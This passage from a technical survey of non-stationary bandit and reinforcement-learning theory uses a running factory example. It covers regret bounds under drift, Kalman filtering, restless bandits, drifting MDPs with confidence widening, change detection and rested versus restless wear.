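| 0.5 | 707 | 7,937 | 1,414 |
| 0.05 | 71 | 1,710 | 1,414 |
| 0.005 | 7 | 368 | 1,414 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,414 |

When yields are very noisy, most of the regret comes from estimating the moving means. Better measurement reduces that regret, but once the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.04, monitoring adds more regret than estimation does.

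The noise-free case shows where the loss from monitoring comes from. Suppose the plant tests each machine once every H rounds and uses the winner until the next tests. The tests lose at most KT/H in total. Between tests, the winner can fall behind by at most twice the movement of the means, which adds a loss of at most 2HV over the horizon. For the plant in the table, the two bounds are equal at H = 1,000, and in general balancing them gives a total of order √(KVT). When V is small, the learner can do better by looking at each arm once and permanently dropping every arm more than 2V behind the leader, since such an arm can never catch up. The remaining arms are always within 4V of the best, so each test loses little, and the total falls to order V√(KT). A learner that does not know V cannot safely drop arms this way.

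Zhang uses a simple example to show how much a learner can lose by not knowing whether or when the environment will change. Machine A always yields exactly 0.50 per round, and B yields 0.25. At an unknown time, B may improve permanently to 0.75. The learner knows everything except whether and when this happens, and one round on B shows whether it has happened yet. If the learner tests B once in 25,000 rounds on average and B never improves, the tests lose a total of 10 over a million rounds. But if B improves early on, the learner takes 25,000 rounds on average to find out and loses 0.25 in each, or 6,250 in total. Testing B once in 1,000 rounds reduces this loss to 250, but increases the loss from testing when B never improves to 250.

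For K arms, let g be the gap in this example and r the regret that the learner accepts if nothing changes. Zhang proves that the best possible worst-case regret after one improvement is, up to constants, the smaller of gT and

g√((K − 1)T) + g²(K − 1)T / (r + g(K − 1)).

A learner with only logarithmic regret when nothing changes has regret of nearly order T after an improvement, even without noise. To reduce its regret after a change to order √T, it must also have regret of order √T in the stationary case.

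This is compatible with the guarantee for Suk and Kpotufe's learner. With ordinary noise, the stationary minimax rate is already √(KT), so monitoring for changes does not increase the order of the regret. With little or no noise, a learner that knows the environment is fixed can have regret of order K, and monitoring can then increase the order. Zhang proves that, in noise-free problems, every learner that does not know V must exceed the rate for known V on some problem by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4). The constant in the proof is 1/128, so the theorem rules out matching that rate exactly only when there are more than about 270 million rounds per arm.

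Zhang leaves open how well a learner can exploit low noise in general without knowing Q or V. One obstacle is that random testing adds noise. Learners such as EXP3.S divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm. If B always yields exactly 0.60 and the plant tests it with probability 0.01, the adjusted reward is 60 in about one round out of a hundred and 0 in the others. Its average is correct, but its variance is about 36, even though the machine has no noise.

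## What changes if the law of the drift is known?

A plant's operators may know more about a machine's drift than its limit. Records from hundreds of similar machines can show how far a yield usually moves in a day, even though nobody can predict its next value. The operators can then describe the drift with a probability model. Regret becomes an average over the courses the model allows, instead of a maximum.

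### Tracking a random walk

Suppose that machine A's mean yield follows a random walk, changing in every round by a normally distributed step with mean zero and variance q. Each batch's yield is the current mean plus normal noise, and we measure yields in units that make the noise variance 1. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, keeps an estimate of the mean, along with the variance p of that estimate's error. It updates these in two steps each round.

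1. When a batch comes in, the filter moves its estimate towards the observed yield by a fraction g = p/(p + 1) of the difference. This reduces the error variance from p to p/(p + 1).
2. The mean then moves again, unseen. The estimate stays where it is, and its error variance rises by q.

If the plant uses A in every round, p settles at the level where the two steps cancel:

p = p/(p + 1) + q, which means that p² = q(p + 1).

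The solution is p = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2, or about √q when q is small.

The fraction g, called the gain, is then also about √q. Each new estimate is 1 − g times the old one plus g times the latest yield, so a yield from j rounds ago has weight g(1 − g)^j. This is the discounting of Garivier and Moulines with γ = 1 − g. The estimate has the smallest possible mean squared error under this model, so the gain is the optimal rate of forgetting. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use the same filter for means that tend to return to a long-run average, and point out that it discounts old data without an explicit rule for discarding them.

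The typical step is σ = √q. The filter's memory is about 1/σ rounds and its typical error is √σ. Under worst-case drift of the same size per round, the best window was σ^(−2/3) rounds and the error was σ^(1/3).

| Typical step σ | Memory, worst-case drift | Error | Memory, random walk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

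A random walk is easier to track than a steady drift because its steps partly cancel. With steps of size σ, a random walk typically moves by σ√w over w rounds, while a steady drift moves by σw.

A plain average of the last w yields does almost as well as the filter. Its error variance is about 1/w + qw/3, which is smallest at w = √(3/q), where it is 15 per cent above the filter's. For estimation, then, knowing the law mainly helps the plant choose the right window.

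The filter also tracks machines that the plant is not using. An idle machine's error variance rises by q per round, so with σ = 0.001 it doubles after about 1,000 idle rounds. Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, uses these variances directly. In each round it draws a mean for every machine from the learner's current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. The longer a machine has been idle, the more its draws vary, so eventually one of them is the highest and the machine is played again.

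### What a random walk costs a bandit learner

A free random walk would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1, so Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (2008), reflect it at the boundaries. For example, a mean of 0.99 that moves up by 0.03 ends at 0.98. Each machine's mean starts at a uniformly random point and moves independently. In the long run every machine averages 0.5, so comparison with the best fixed arm is uninformative for the plant. The better of two machines in each round averages two thirds, so a plant that never switches loses a sixth of a batch per round against the dynamic oracle. Slivkins and Upfal measure steady-state regret, the smallest upper bound on the average loss per round that holds over every sufficiently long stretch.

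In the first version of the problem, each play reveals the arm's current mean exactly. After t idle rounds, an arm's mean has probably moved by no more than about σ√t. If that is too little to close the gap to the leading arm, the learner leaves the arm idle. Otherwise, it queues the arm for testing. SnoozeIt uses the same idea with a drift limit, but under the random walk an arm can stay idle much longer. With σ = 0.001, an arm that is 0.2 behind can stay idle for about 40,000 rounds, ignoring logarithms, whereas a drift limit of 0.001 guarantees only 100 rounds.

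Each test of a machine whose expected reward is f below the best loses f. Such a machine needs a test about every f²/σ² rounds, so the loss is about σ²/f per round. Averaged over gaps f between σ and 1, this loss is of order σ², up to a logarithmic factor. Slivkins and Upfal prove a bound of order Kσ² log²(1/σ) for K machines, provided K is not too large compared with 1/√σ.

They prove that no learner can improve on this guarantee, except possibly in the logarithmic factors. The two best arms are within σ/4 of each other with probability of order Kσ. When they are, either may be ahead by σ/4 in the next round, so any choice loses an amount of order σ on average. Multiplying this loss by the probability gives an average loss of order Kσ² per round.

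If a play shows only a noisy reward, as in the plant, their bound rises to order Kσ, up to logarithms. When the arms have different volatilities, σ² is the average of the squared volatilities. The learner is UCB, restarted at regular intervals, with an extra term of σ√(8t log t) in the index to allow for drift. The filter's error may explain why the rate is σ, since two machines are within √σ of each other for a fraction of order √σ of the time, and a wrong choice then loses at most about √σ in reward.

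Slivkins and Upfal give only the lower bound Kσ² for this version and leave the gap open. For two machines with normal noise, the same heuristic suggests that σ is the right order. Even a plant that saw both yields in every round would have errors of about √σ in its estimates, and would often choose the worse machine when the two were that close.

The table compares these rates with two guarantees for EXP3 restarted on a schedule, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

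| Learner | Loss per round | At σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted EXP3, analysed with a variation budget of σT | σ^(1/3) | 0.1 |
| Restarted EXP3, analysed for a random walk | σ^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| UCB with a drift term | σ | 0.001 |
| Learner that sees the current mean of the arm it plays | σ² | 0.000001 |

The first two rows differ only in the analysis and the restart interval it leads to. Under a budget, the best arm at the start of a batch of b rounds may fall behind by σb. Under a random walk, another arm can overtake it only by starting within about σ√b of it. An arm starts that close with probability about σ√b, and the resulting loss is about σ√b, so the average loss is only about σ²b.

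### Jumps and drift on one scale

Min and Russo ask how much information a learner needs to keep up with the best arm. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Let h be the entropy rate of the best arm. For the processes considered here, this is the uncertainty about which arm is best in the next round that remains when one knows the best arm in every earlier round. For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that Thompson sampling loses at most

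√(Kh/2) per round.

The proof bounds regret using the information the learner gains. In each round, the squared expected regret is at most K/2 times the information that the reward provides about the best arms. Over T rounds, the learner cannot gain more information than the sequence of best arms contains, which is Th. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, total regret is then at most T√(Kh/2).

This makes jumps and smooth drift comparable. If the better of two machines changes on average every τ rounds, h is at most about (1 + ln τ)/τ. Suppose that in one plant the better machine changes with probability 1/10,000 each round. In another, both means vary smoothly, and the correlation between a machine's means s rounds apart is exp(−s²/(2r²)). The better machine in the second plant then changes about every πr rounds, which is about every 10,000 rounds when r = 3,183. For yields between 0 and 1,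 the loss in both plants is therefore bounded by 0.032 per round.

The two plants may not be equally hard, even though their bounds are equal. Min and Russo show that for each τ some environment forces a loss of order √(K/τ), but the entropy rate does not measure how far apart the arms are. In Slivkins and Upfal's model with σ = 0.001, two machines switch places as the better one about once in 900 rounds, mostly in bursts while they are nearly tied. The entropy bound is then of order √σ, up to a logarithmic factor, but an algorithm can achieve a loss of order σ.

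To handle near-ties, Min and Russo follow a less demanding target, which changes arms only when its current arm is more than D behind the best. Following this target instead of the best arm loses at most D per round. If the gaps between arms move by v per round on average, the target changes at most about v/D times per round, so the total loss per round is of order D + √(Kv/D). The best D is (Kv)^(1/3), which recovers the rate for a variation budget.

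Entropy has an advantage over counting changes because changes that affect all arms alike add nothing to it, and neither do predictable changes. In Min and Russo's simulations with two arms, regret depended on how fast the arms moved relative to each other and hardly at all on how fast they moved together. As an example of predictable change, if two machines swap yields exactly every 100 rounds and the plant knows the schedule, the best arm changes 10,000 times in a million rounds, but the entropy rate is zero.

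Knowing the law helps only if the law is favourable. The staircase that Besbes and colleagues used for their lower bound is a probability model, and a learner that knows it still incurs at least the regret in that bound. Min and Russo generalise this using von Neumann's minimax theorem. Under technical conditions, the smallest worst-case regret equals the regret of the best learner that knows the law, when the law is the least favourable one.

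### When one machine tells the plant about another

So far each arm has moved independently, but in a real plant one hidden condition, such as humidity, can affect several machines. Gornet, Mo and Sinopoli (2025), in *A Control Theory inspired Exploration Method for a Linear Bandit*, model this with a hidden state vector z that follows a linear rule with random disturbances:

z_{t+1} = Γz_t + disturbance, and reward = a · z_t + noise,

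where Γ is a known matrix and the vector a describes the chosen action. A batch on machine A now also improves the estimate for B, and a Kalman filter for the whole vector works out by how much.

Gornet and colleagues propose two ways to use the filter. Kalman-UCB scores an action by its predicted reward plus the uncertainty of that prediction. IDEA scores it by its predicted reward plus a measure of how much the action would improve the estimate of the hidden state. They designed IDEA for problems with far more actions than rounds. Regret grows linearly for both methods, and for every other learner except in special cases, because new disturbances keep the filter's error from vanishing.

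If the plant does not know Γ, it has to learn how to predict rewards. *Restless Bandit Problem with Rewards Generated by a Linear Gaussian Dynamical System* (Gornet and Sinopoli, 2024) predicts each action's next reward as a weighted sum of the last s rewards, whichever actions produced them. The right weights depend on both the action being predicted and the sequence of actions that produced those rewards, so the learner needs a separate set of weights for each combination. For two machines and s = 10, there are 2,048 sets of ten weights. A smaller s requires fewer sets but leaves out more of the past rewards.

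### Why planning stays hard

A filter gives the plant a measure of its uncertainty about each machine, but the plant still has to decide which one to use. In many control problems, one can design the estimator and the decision rule separately. Gornet and colleagues show that this separation fails in their bandit because the chosen action determines what the learner observes. The separation would hold if the learner saw every action's reward. They conclude that exact planning is intractable, but their argument shows only that the equations have no closed-form solution in general.

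A stronger hardness result exists for restless bandits, which Whittle introduced in 1988. Each arm has a state that changes by a known random rule whether or not the learner plays it. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example of why planning matters. Suppose every batch on machine A succeeds while A is in a good state and fails while it is in a bad one, and A changes state with probability 0.01 per round. Machine B succeeds half of the time. After a failure on A, the chance that A is good again rises towards one half but never reaches it, so a plant that always picks the machine more likely to succeed on the next batch never returns to A.

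That is a serious mistake. Fifty rounds after the failure, A is good with probability 0.32, so testing A with one batch yields 0.18 fewer successes on average than running the batch on B. But if A is good, the plant can expect 99 further successes before the next failure, about 49 more than B would give over the same rounds.

An index policy computes such a value for each machine separately and uses the machine with the highest. Ortner and colleagues prove that every index policy is suboptimal in some restless bandit. In their example, adding a third machine changes which of the other two the learner should play first, because the benefit of testing a machine depends on which other machines are available.

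Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Slivkins and Upfal note that the problem remains this hard when every state changes deterministically, and even when the plan only needs to be approximately optimal. The number of possible schedules is therefore enough to make the problem hard, even when the law of the drift is known and involves no chance.

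Particular problems can have good methods even though the general problem is hard. Slivkins and Upfal's queue of arms to test is simple to run and loses only logarithmic factors when playing an arm reveals its mean. Whittle's index for an arm is the payment for leaving it idle that would make the learner indifferent between playing it and not. Hung, Hsieh and Wang (2025), in *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee*, report that this index is asymptotically optimal under a condition called indexability. They also let the transition rules drift within a budget and, using a relaxed definition of regret, prove regret of order T^(3/4) for a fixed budget.

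### Is a known random law still non-stationary?

Knowing the law of the drift also raises a question of definition, because the usual test for non-stationarity, whether the reward distributions change, can classify the same problem both ways. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows this with two machines. Machine A succeeds with probability 0.8. Machine B depends on a hidden setting that makes every batch succeed or every batch fail, and that resets at random in each round with equal odds. We can describe B's mean as jumping between 0 and 1, or treat B as a fair coin whose mean is always 0.5.

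The choice of description affects the regret. An oracle that sees the hidden setting earns 0.9 per round, while no learner can earn more than 0.8. A plant that always uses A earns this maximum, yet its dynamic regret over a million rounds is 100,000. The description can also lead the learner to choose badly. Thompson sampling based on the jumping mean gives B a mean of 1 with probability one half, so it uses B in half of all rounds and earns only 0.65 per round.

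Liu and colleagues instead call a bandit stationary if the joint distribution of the rewards from any sequence of actions does not depend on the rounds in which the learner takes them. The coin machine is stationary in this sense, but the reflected random walk is not, since two batches on A have nearly the same mean if they are one round apart and nearly unrelated means if they are several million rounds apart. In probability theory, however, the reflected walk is stationary because its distribution is the same at every date. Min and Russo warn about this clash of terms. The plant may therefore have to keep learning about a drifting machine even if the law of the drift never changes.

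Liu and colleagues would ideally compare a learner with the best policy that has no access to hidden information. Ortner and colleagues do this for restless bandits whose arms have finitely many states. Their benchmark is the best policy that can be chosen with knowledge of the law but, like the learner, observes only the state of the arm it plays. A learner that doesn't know the law at the start can achieve regret of order √T against this benchmark, up to logarithmic factors, so its regret per round goes to zero even where dynamic regret is linear.

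The constant in this bound is very large because it contains a product over all arms of four times the arm's longest average time to get from one state to another. For two machines that each switch between two states with probability 0.01, the product is 160,000. Even without the other factors, the bound exceeds the horizon until the plant has run for about 26 billion rounds.

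## What happens when actions also change the state of the world?

In an MDP, both the rewards and the transition probabilities can drift. Wear might lower a machine's yield or make the machine more likely to break when the plant runs it at high speed.

### How transition errors compound

Suppose a production run lasts 100 batches. A working machine yields 1 per batch, and a broken one yields nothing for the rest of the run. If the machine breaks with probability 0.001 after each batch, the expected total yield is 95.2. If the probability rises to 0.002, the expected total falls to 90.7. This change of 0.001 in a transition probability lowers the total by 4.5, whereas a drop of 0.001 in the yield per batch would lower it by only 0.1. A breakdown eliminates the yield from all remaining batches, so over H batches a small transition error ε can reduce the total by about εH²/2, compared with εH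 for a reward error of the same size.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) derives general bounds on how much the optimal values of a discounted MDP can move when the MDP changes. In a discounted MDP, a reward n rounds ahead counts γ^n times as much as one now, so the learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. A change in the rewards can move the optimal values by up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, and a change in the transition probabilities can move them by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ)² times its size. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

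Zhang and colleagues treat drift as a path through the space of MDPs. Their bound on how far the optimal values move has a term for the path's length, plus terms for its curvature and for near-ties between actions. But a standard argument bounds the movement by the length alone, because the optimal value does not jump when one action overtakes another. The extra terms may help a learner decide when to adapt, but the bound does not show that curvature or near-ties move the values any further.

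Because the two kinds of change have such different effects, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give each its own variation budget. If r_t(s, a) is the mean reward of action a in state s, and p_t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, the budgets are caps on the sums

Σ_t max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)| ≤ V_r,

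Σ_t max_{s,a} Σ_{s′} |p_{t+1}(s′ | s, a) − p_t(s′ | s, a)| ≤ V_p.

When the chance of a breakdown rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the chance of no breakdown falls by the same amount, so the change adds 0.002 to the second sum. If an action that always led to one state now always leads to another, the change adds 2.

The oracle needs adjusting too, because the best action now depends on the state that earlier actions produced. In each round, Cheung and colleagues compare the learner's reward with the best long-run average reward the MDP would allow if it stopped changing at that moment. A policy that exploits the changes could earn more than this benchmark, but they prove the difference is smaller than their regret bound.

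### A furnace that seems stuck

The standard optimistic method for stationary MDPs is UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. It estimates the reward and transition probabilities of every action in every state and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then picks the MDP within these margins that has the highest long-run reward and follows the best policy for that MDP. With S states and K actions, its regret is at most of order DS√(KT), up to logarithms. The diameter D is the expected number of rounds the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. The bound depends on D because a learner that lands in the wrong state may need D rounds to recover.

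The proof requires the margins to contain at least one MDP with a small diameter. In a stationary problem, the true MDP meets this requirement. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in which the obvious adaptation to drift, using only the last w rounds of data, violates it.

We can picture it as a furnace that is either hot or cold and has two controls, X and Y. Under the first wiring, Y changes the temperature and X does nothing, and under the second, their roles are swapped. The plant can always change the temperature in one round, so the diameter is 1 throughout. For 200 rounds, the plant uses X when the furnace is cold and Y when it is hot, and for the next 200 it does the opposite.

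| Rounds | Wiring | Furnace | Control used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | First | Cold | X | None |
| 101 | Second | Cold | X | Heats up |
| 102–200 | Second | Hot | Y | None |
| 201–300 | First | Hot | X | None |
| 301 | Second | Hot | X | Cools down |
| 302–400 | Second | Cold | Y | None |

In each state, X has changed the temperature once in 101 attempts and Y never in 99. Averaging over the whole window therefore gives an estimate of about 101 rounds to change the temperature, and this estimate grows in proportion to the window. Allowing for the margins of error lowers it, but not enough. With a window of 40,000 rounds, a horizon of a million and a one per cent chance of error, even the most favourable MDP within the margins needs about 11 rounds to change the temperature. In general, for a window of w rounds, that MDP needs at least order √(w / ln w) rounds.

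The example shows that the proof fails, but it doesn't show that UCRL2 performs badly, because the plant followed a rule that UCRL2 had not chosen. Although Cheung and colleagues present the example as a danger of drift, the wiring changes only three times, so the furnace is piecewise stationary with four segments and V_p = 6. A learner that restarted at each change would never mix data from the two wirings. Earlier analyses of piecewise stationary MDPs avoid the problem by dividing the horizon into equal intervals and counting every interval that contains a change as a total loss. This approach leaves no usable intervals if the transition probabilities change in every round.

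### Confidence widening

Cheung and colleagues solve this by adding a constant η to the margin around every estimated set of transition probabilities. The learner then considers MDPs that its recent data seem to rule out, including some in which the furnace responds quickly. Their proof has two cases for each time the learner computes a new policy.

- If the current transition probabilities lie within the widened margins, then the margins contain an MDP with diameter at most D, and the usual argument works. The extra optimism costs an amount of order Dη per round.
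- If they lie outside, the probabilities must have moved by more than η within the window. The budget allows this in about V_p/η windows at most, and the learner loses at most about w in each.

Adding the cost of estimating the MDP from w rounds gives a regret of order

DηT + wV_p/η + DST√(K/w).

For a fixed diameter, the first two terms balance at η = √(wV_p/T), where both are of order √(wV_pT). Longer windows increase these terms and reduce the third, so the best window is of order √(T/V_p) and the regret is of order V_p^(1/4)T^(3/4). The full bound, up to logarithms, is

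D(V_r + V_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) K^(1/2) T^(3/4).

For a furnace with diameter D = 1, both budgets equal to 1 and a horizon of a million rounds, the theorem's formulas give a window of about 3,900 rounds and a widening of 0.09. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 93,000, compared with 12,600 for a two-armed bandit with V = 1. With a diameter of 10, the bound would be ten times larger, about 930,000, which is almost worthless over a million rounds. With only one state, there are no transitions to estimate, and the method recovers the bandit rate of V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

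Tuning w and η requires knowing both budgets. If the learner uses a fixed formula that ignores them, the bound is proportional to V_r + V_p + 1 instead of its fourth root. Cheung and colleagues therefore have a second learner choose w and η. Their bandit-over-RL method divides the horizon into blocks and treats each pair of values as an arm of a bandit. At the start of each block, a variant of EXP3 picks a pair, and the widened learner restarts with those values. The reward it earns in the block is the reward for that arm.

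The settings used in one block affect the state in which the next begins, so the EXP3 variant has to work even when rewards depend on its past choices. The method achieves the same T^(3/4) rate without knowing either budget.

### Can a learner do without widening?

In a longer version of the work, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) show that the learner can leave out widening if, for every pair of states, some action leads from the first to the second with at least a fixed probability throughout the horizon. If X always had at least a 10 per cent chance of changing the furnace's temperature, any average of its past probabilities would also be at least 10 per cent, and the furnace could not seem stuck. The furnace violates this condition because the useful control keeps changing. They also show that an inventory problem with a fixed cost per order satisfies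 the condition under a mild assumption about demand.

Episodic problems avoid the difficulty differently. An episode lasts H steps and then starts afresh, like the production runs above, so no state can trap the learner for longer than H steps and the proof needs no diameter. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe RestartQ-UCB, a method by Mao and other researchers for this setting. It never estimates transition probabilities. Instead, it keeps a table of how much reward each action is worth in each state and step, and resets the table on a schedule. Over T episodes, its regret is of order

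H^(5/3)(SKV)^(1/3)T^(2/3),

up to logarithms, where V is the sum of the two budgets and counts changes at every step of an episode. Drifting transitions therefore do not in themselves force the slower T^(3/4) rate.

RestartQ-UCB still uses extra optimism. It raises each value by twice the sum of the reward budget and H times the transition budget, both for the period between two resets. The factor H is there because transition errors compound. Neither result removes the general need for widening in MDPs that continue without resets.

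### Detecting changes in an MDP

DARLING, by Gerogiannis and colleagues, extends detection and restarting from bandits to episodic MDPs. It combines any good algorithm for stationary MDPs with a separate change detector, much as the bandit version does.

1. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. In all other episodes, the stationary algorithm decides.
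2. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps a history of the rewards from probing episodes.
3. For each possible next state, it also records a 1 if the action led there and a 0 if it did not. A change in a transition probability then appears as a change in the average of a sequence of zeros and ones.
4. If a test finds a change in any history, DARLING restarts from scratch at the end of the episode.

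The stationary algorithm never learns from probing episodes, so its original guarantee still applies between restarts. Ten states, two actions and 20 steps give 400 reward histories and 4,000 transition histories to test.

That is impossible if the number of states is infinite. DARLING therefore has a second version for linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of each state and action. It probes only d state-action pairs per step, whose features together cover every direction in which the MDP can change. It tests whether the average features of the next state have changed, instead of recording which state came next.

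The table gives the regret over T episodes and L segments, omitting logarithmic factors. The bounds for MASTER are those its analysis would give if its proof were correct.

| | Finite table of states | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| MASTER | √(SKH⁵LT) | √(d³H⁴LT) |
| DARLING | √(SKH³LT) | √(d²H³LT) |
| Lower bound for any learner | √(SKH³LT) | √(d²H³LT) |

Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved the lower bounds, the first for piecewise stationary episodic MDPs. In their hard case for a finite table, one combination of state, action and step slightly raises the chance of reaching a rewarding state, and the combination may change with each segment. The learner in effect faces a bandit with about SKH arms and rewards of up to H. In a segment of n episodes, it cannot reliably detect an increase of √(SKH/n) in that chance, so it loses about H√(SKHn). Over L equal segments, these losses add up to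 √(SKH³LT).

The same construction also gives a lower bound for drift if, as in the bandit case, we choose the number of segments so that the jumps use up a transition budget V. The bound is of order H^(4/3)(SKV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is smaller than RestartQ-UCB's guarantee only by a factor of H^(1/3). Up to that factor, a sequence of jumps is again the hardest case for a variation budget.

### What DARLING assumes

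DARLING's guarantee requires that segments be long enough for the detector to work, as in the bandit version, and that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability. The second condition excludes problems where only a long sequence of correct actions leads to the reward. If there are two actions and only one sequence of 20 is right, random actions complete it about once in a million episodes. The linear version needs to reach only the d chosen pairs, each with probability at least 1/(2d), but it has to find them first. With five features, two actions, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, the theorem requires about 7,400 episodes of random actions after every restart.

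The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to in the table. In the hard case for a finite table, the learner cannot be in the starting state during the later steps, which violates the reachability condition. The bounds therefore apply to different classes of MDP, and a learner might do better than the lower bound when both of DARLING's conditions hold.

The first condition is hard to meet over ordinary horizons. In the earlier example with ten states, two actions, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, the theorem's formula gives one probing episode in about 2,600, or about 20 in total, so each combination of state, action and step gets one observation on average. The test that Gerogiannis and colleagues use in their simulations requires at least 14 observations to detect even a change from never happening to always happening. If random actions reach each state with probability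 0.1, collecting 14 observations of each combination takes about 730,000 episodes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in simulations of five problems with a finite table of states and five linear ones, each for 50,000 episodes. In the piecewise stationary versions, the average number of changes was about 9, 76 or 660. DARLING earned more reward than every competitor in all of these versions, even though most of the problems violated the conditions of the theorem. It also outperformed its competitors when the MDPs drifted smoothly, including RestartQ-UCB, which has a guarantee for drift and needs to know how much the environment changes.

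It is unclear how much of this success comes from detecting changes. If the simulations used the theorem's formula exactly, the detector would have had too little data to raise many alarms in problems of the size above. Gerogiannis and colleagues also found that the choice of which pairs to probe hardly affected performance in the linear problems. Both points would make sense if much of the advantage came from the stationary algorithms inside DARLING. Running those algorithms without a detector, as Huang and colleagues did for bandits, would show how much the detector contributes. The comparison with MASTER is weak evidence on this point, because MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in an MDP with a finite table before about 10¹⁹ episodes.

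### The computing time that each change requires

So far the difficulty has been a lack of data, but computing time can also be a problem. Even if the exact change to the plant's MDP is known, its effect on the value of every state still has to be computed. Peng and Papadimitriou (2024) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that this can take almost as long as solving the whole problem again.

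In one setting, the learner has already solved an episodic MDP, and each update changes a single state-action pair by moving probability from one next state to another. After each update, the learner only has to estimate the starting state's value well enough to tell whether it is above H/4 or below H/100. In the worst case, the average time per update is still nearly proportional to SKH, the number of combinations of state, action and step. When each action has only a few possible next states, recalculating everything takes about as long.

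The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, the widely accepted conjecture that no method for the general satisfiability problem is much faster in the worst case than trying every assignment of true and false to the variables. Suppose we have two lists of n sets and want to decide whether some set in the second list is contained in a set in the first. The conjecture implies that no method can do this much faster than comparing all n² pairs.

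Peng and Papadimitriou turn this into a changing MDP. Each set in the first list becomes an action that leads to a random element of that set. An element leads to a reward if it belongs to the current set from the second list. The value of the starting state then shows how much of the current set the best action covers. Because the sets are small, loading the next one takes only a few updates, and the whole search needs little more than n updates. If the search must take about n² steps in total, each update must take nearly n steps on average.

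Adding a new action takes much less computation, because it can only raise the values. Their algorithm passes on an increase only when it is large enough to matter, which can happen only a limited number of times for each state. Keeping the values accurate to within ε takes time of order H⁵/ε³ per added action on average, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. With 20 steps, two actions and ε = 1, this is less than SKH once there are more than about 80,000 states.

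The authors suggest that restarting may be better than updating after every change. The theorem supports this only in part, since it concerns worst-case computing time and does not compare the regret of the two approaches. It also does not cover learners that approximate the values with a function, such as a neural network, instead of storing them in a table.

The theorem also has little bearing on slow drift, because its updates are jumps. During the search, an element that led to a reward with certainty suddenly leads to none, or the reverse. If the probabilities move only slightly, the learner can wait before recalculating. Nonaka and colleagues prove that the optimal value of an action changes by at most the movement in rewards plus half the product of the movement in transition probabilities and the largest value. If the transition probabilities at each of 20 steps move by 0.000001 per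 episode, measured as in V_p, and the rewards stay fixed, the values change by at most 0.0002 per episode. A plant that can tolerate an error of 1 then needs to recalculate only once in 5,000 episodes.

A learner can also use the newest data without computing a new policy in every round. Cheung and colleagues' sliding-window learner keeps its policy until the window length has passed or it has doubled its data on some state-action pair. How often a learner recalculates its policy is therefore a separate choice from how far back its data goes.

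Nonaka and colleagues also show that a restart need not erase everything. If the learner knows the budgets, it can raise each value in its table by the most that the optimum could have changed, instead of resetting it to the maximum. Another of their rules restarts only when the expected gain covers the cost of relearning. Suppose that the plant now earns 60 per period, once earned 90, and would earn 40 in the period it spent relearning. With N periods left, restarting pays if

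40 + 90(N − 1) > 60N,

which is true from two periods onwards. In their simulations, these changes reduced RestartQ-UCB's regret by 74 per cent in randomly generated MDPs and by 91 per cent in a problem designed to be hard to explore. The rule assumes that the plant can earn 90 again, which is plausible after a change of wiring but not if the machine has worn out.

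## Is wear caused by use different from change that comes with time?

Suppose machine A loses some yield with every batch it processes but doesn't change while idle. Machine B rusts at the same speed whether or not the plant uses it. Bandit theory calls A's change rested, because the arm (here, the machine) doesn't change while it rests, and B's change restless. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, write the mean reward of an arm as μ(t, n), where t is the date and n is the number of times the learner has already used the arm. The mean reward depends only on t for a restless arm and only on n for a rested one.

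In the bandit problems so far, the jumps and drift were all restless, so the plant's choices affected what it earned and learned but not the machines. With rested arms, its choices also determine which yields are left for later.

### Regret against the best whole plan

Dynamic regret can be misleading when arms are rested, because the best arm in each round depends on what the learner has already done. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth) gives an example in which it hides a large loss. A plant chooses between two machines over T rounds. The first yields 1/T the first time it is used, 2/T the second time and so on, while the second always yields 0.1. A plant that always uses the second machine has no dynamic regret, because the first, still unused, would have yielded only 1/T in any round. Over a million rounds the plant earns 100,000,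 but it could have earned 500,000 by always using the first machine.

Dynamic regret can also show a loss where there is none. Suppose the plant has four batches to process and knows how both machines wear with use.

| Mean yield of | First batch | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Machine B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

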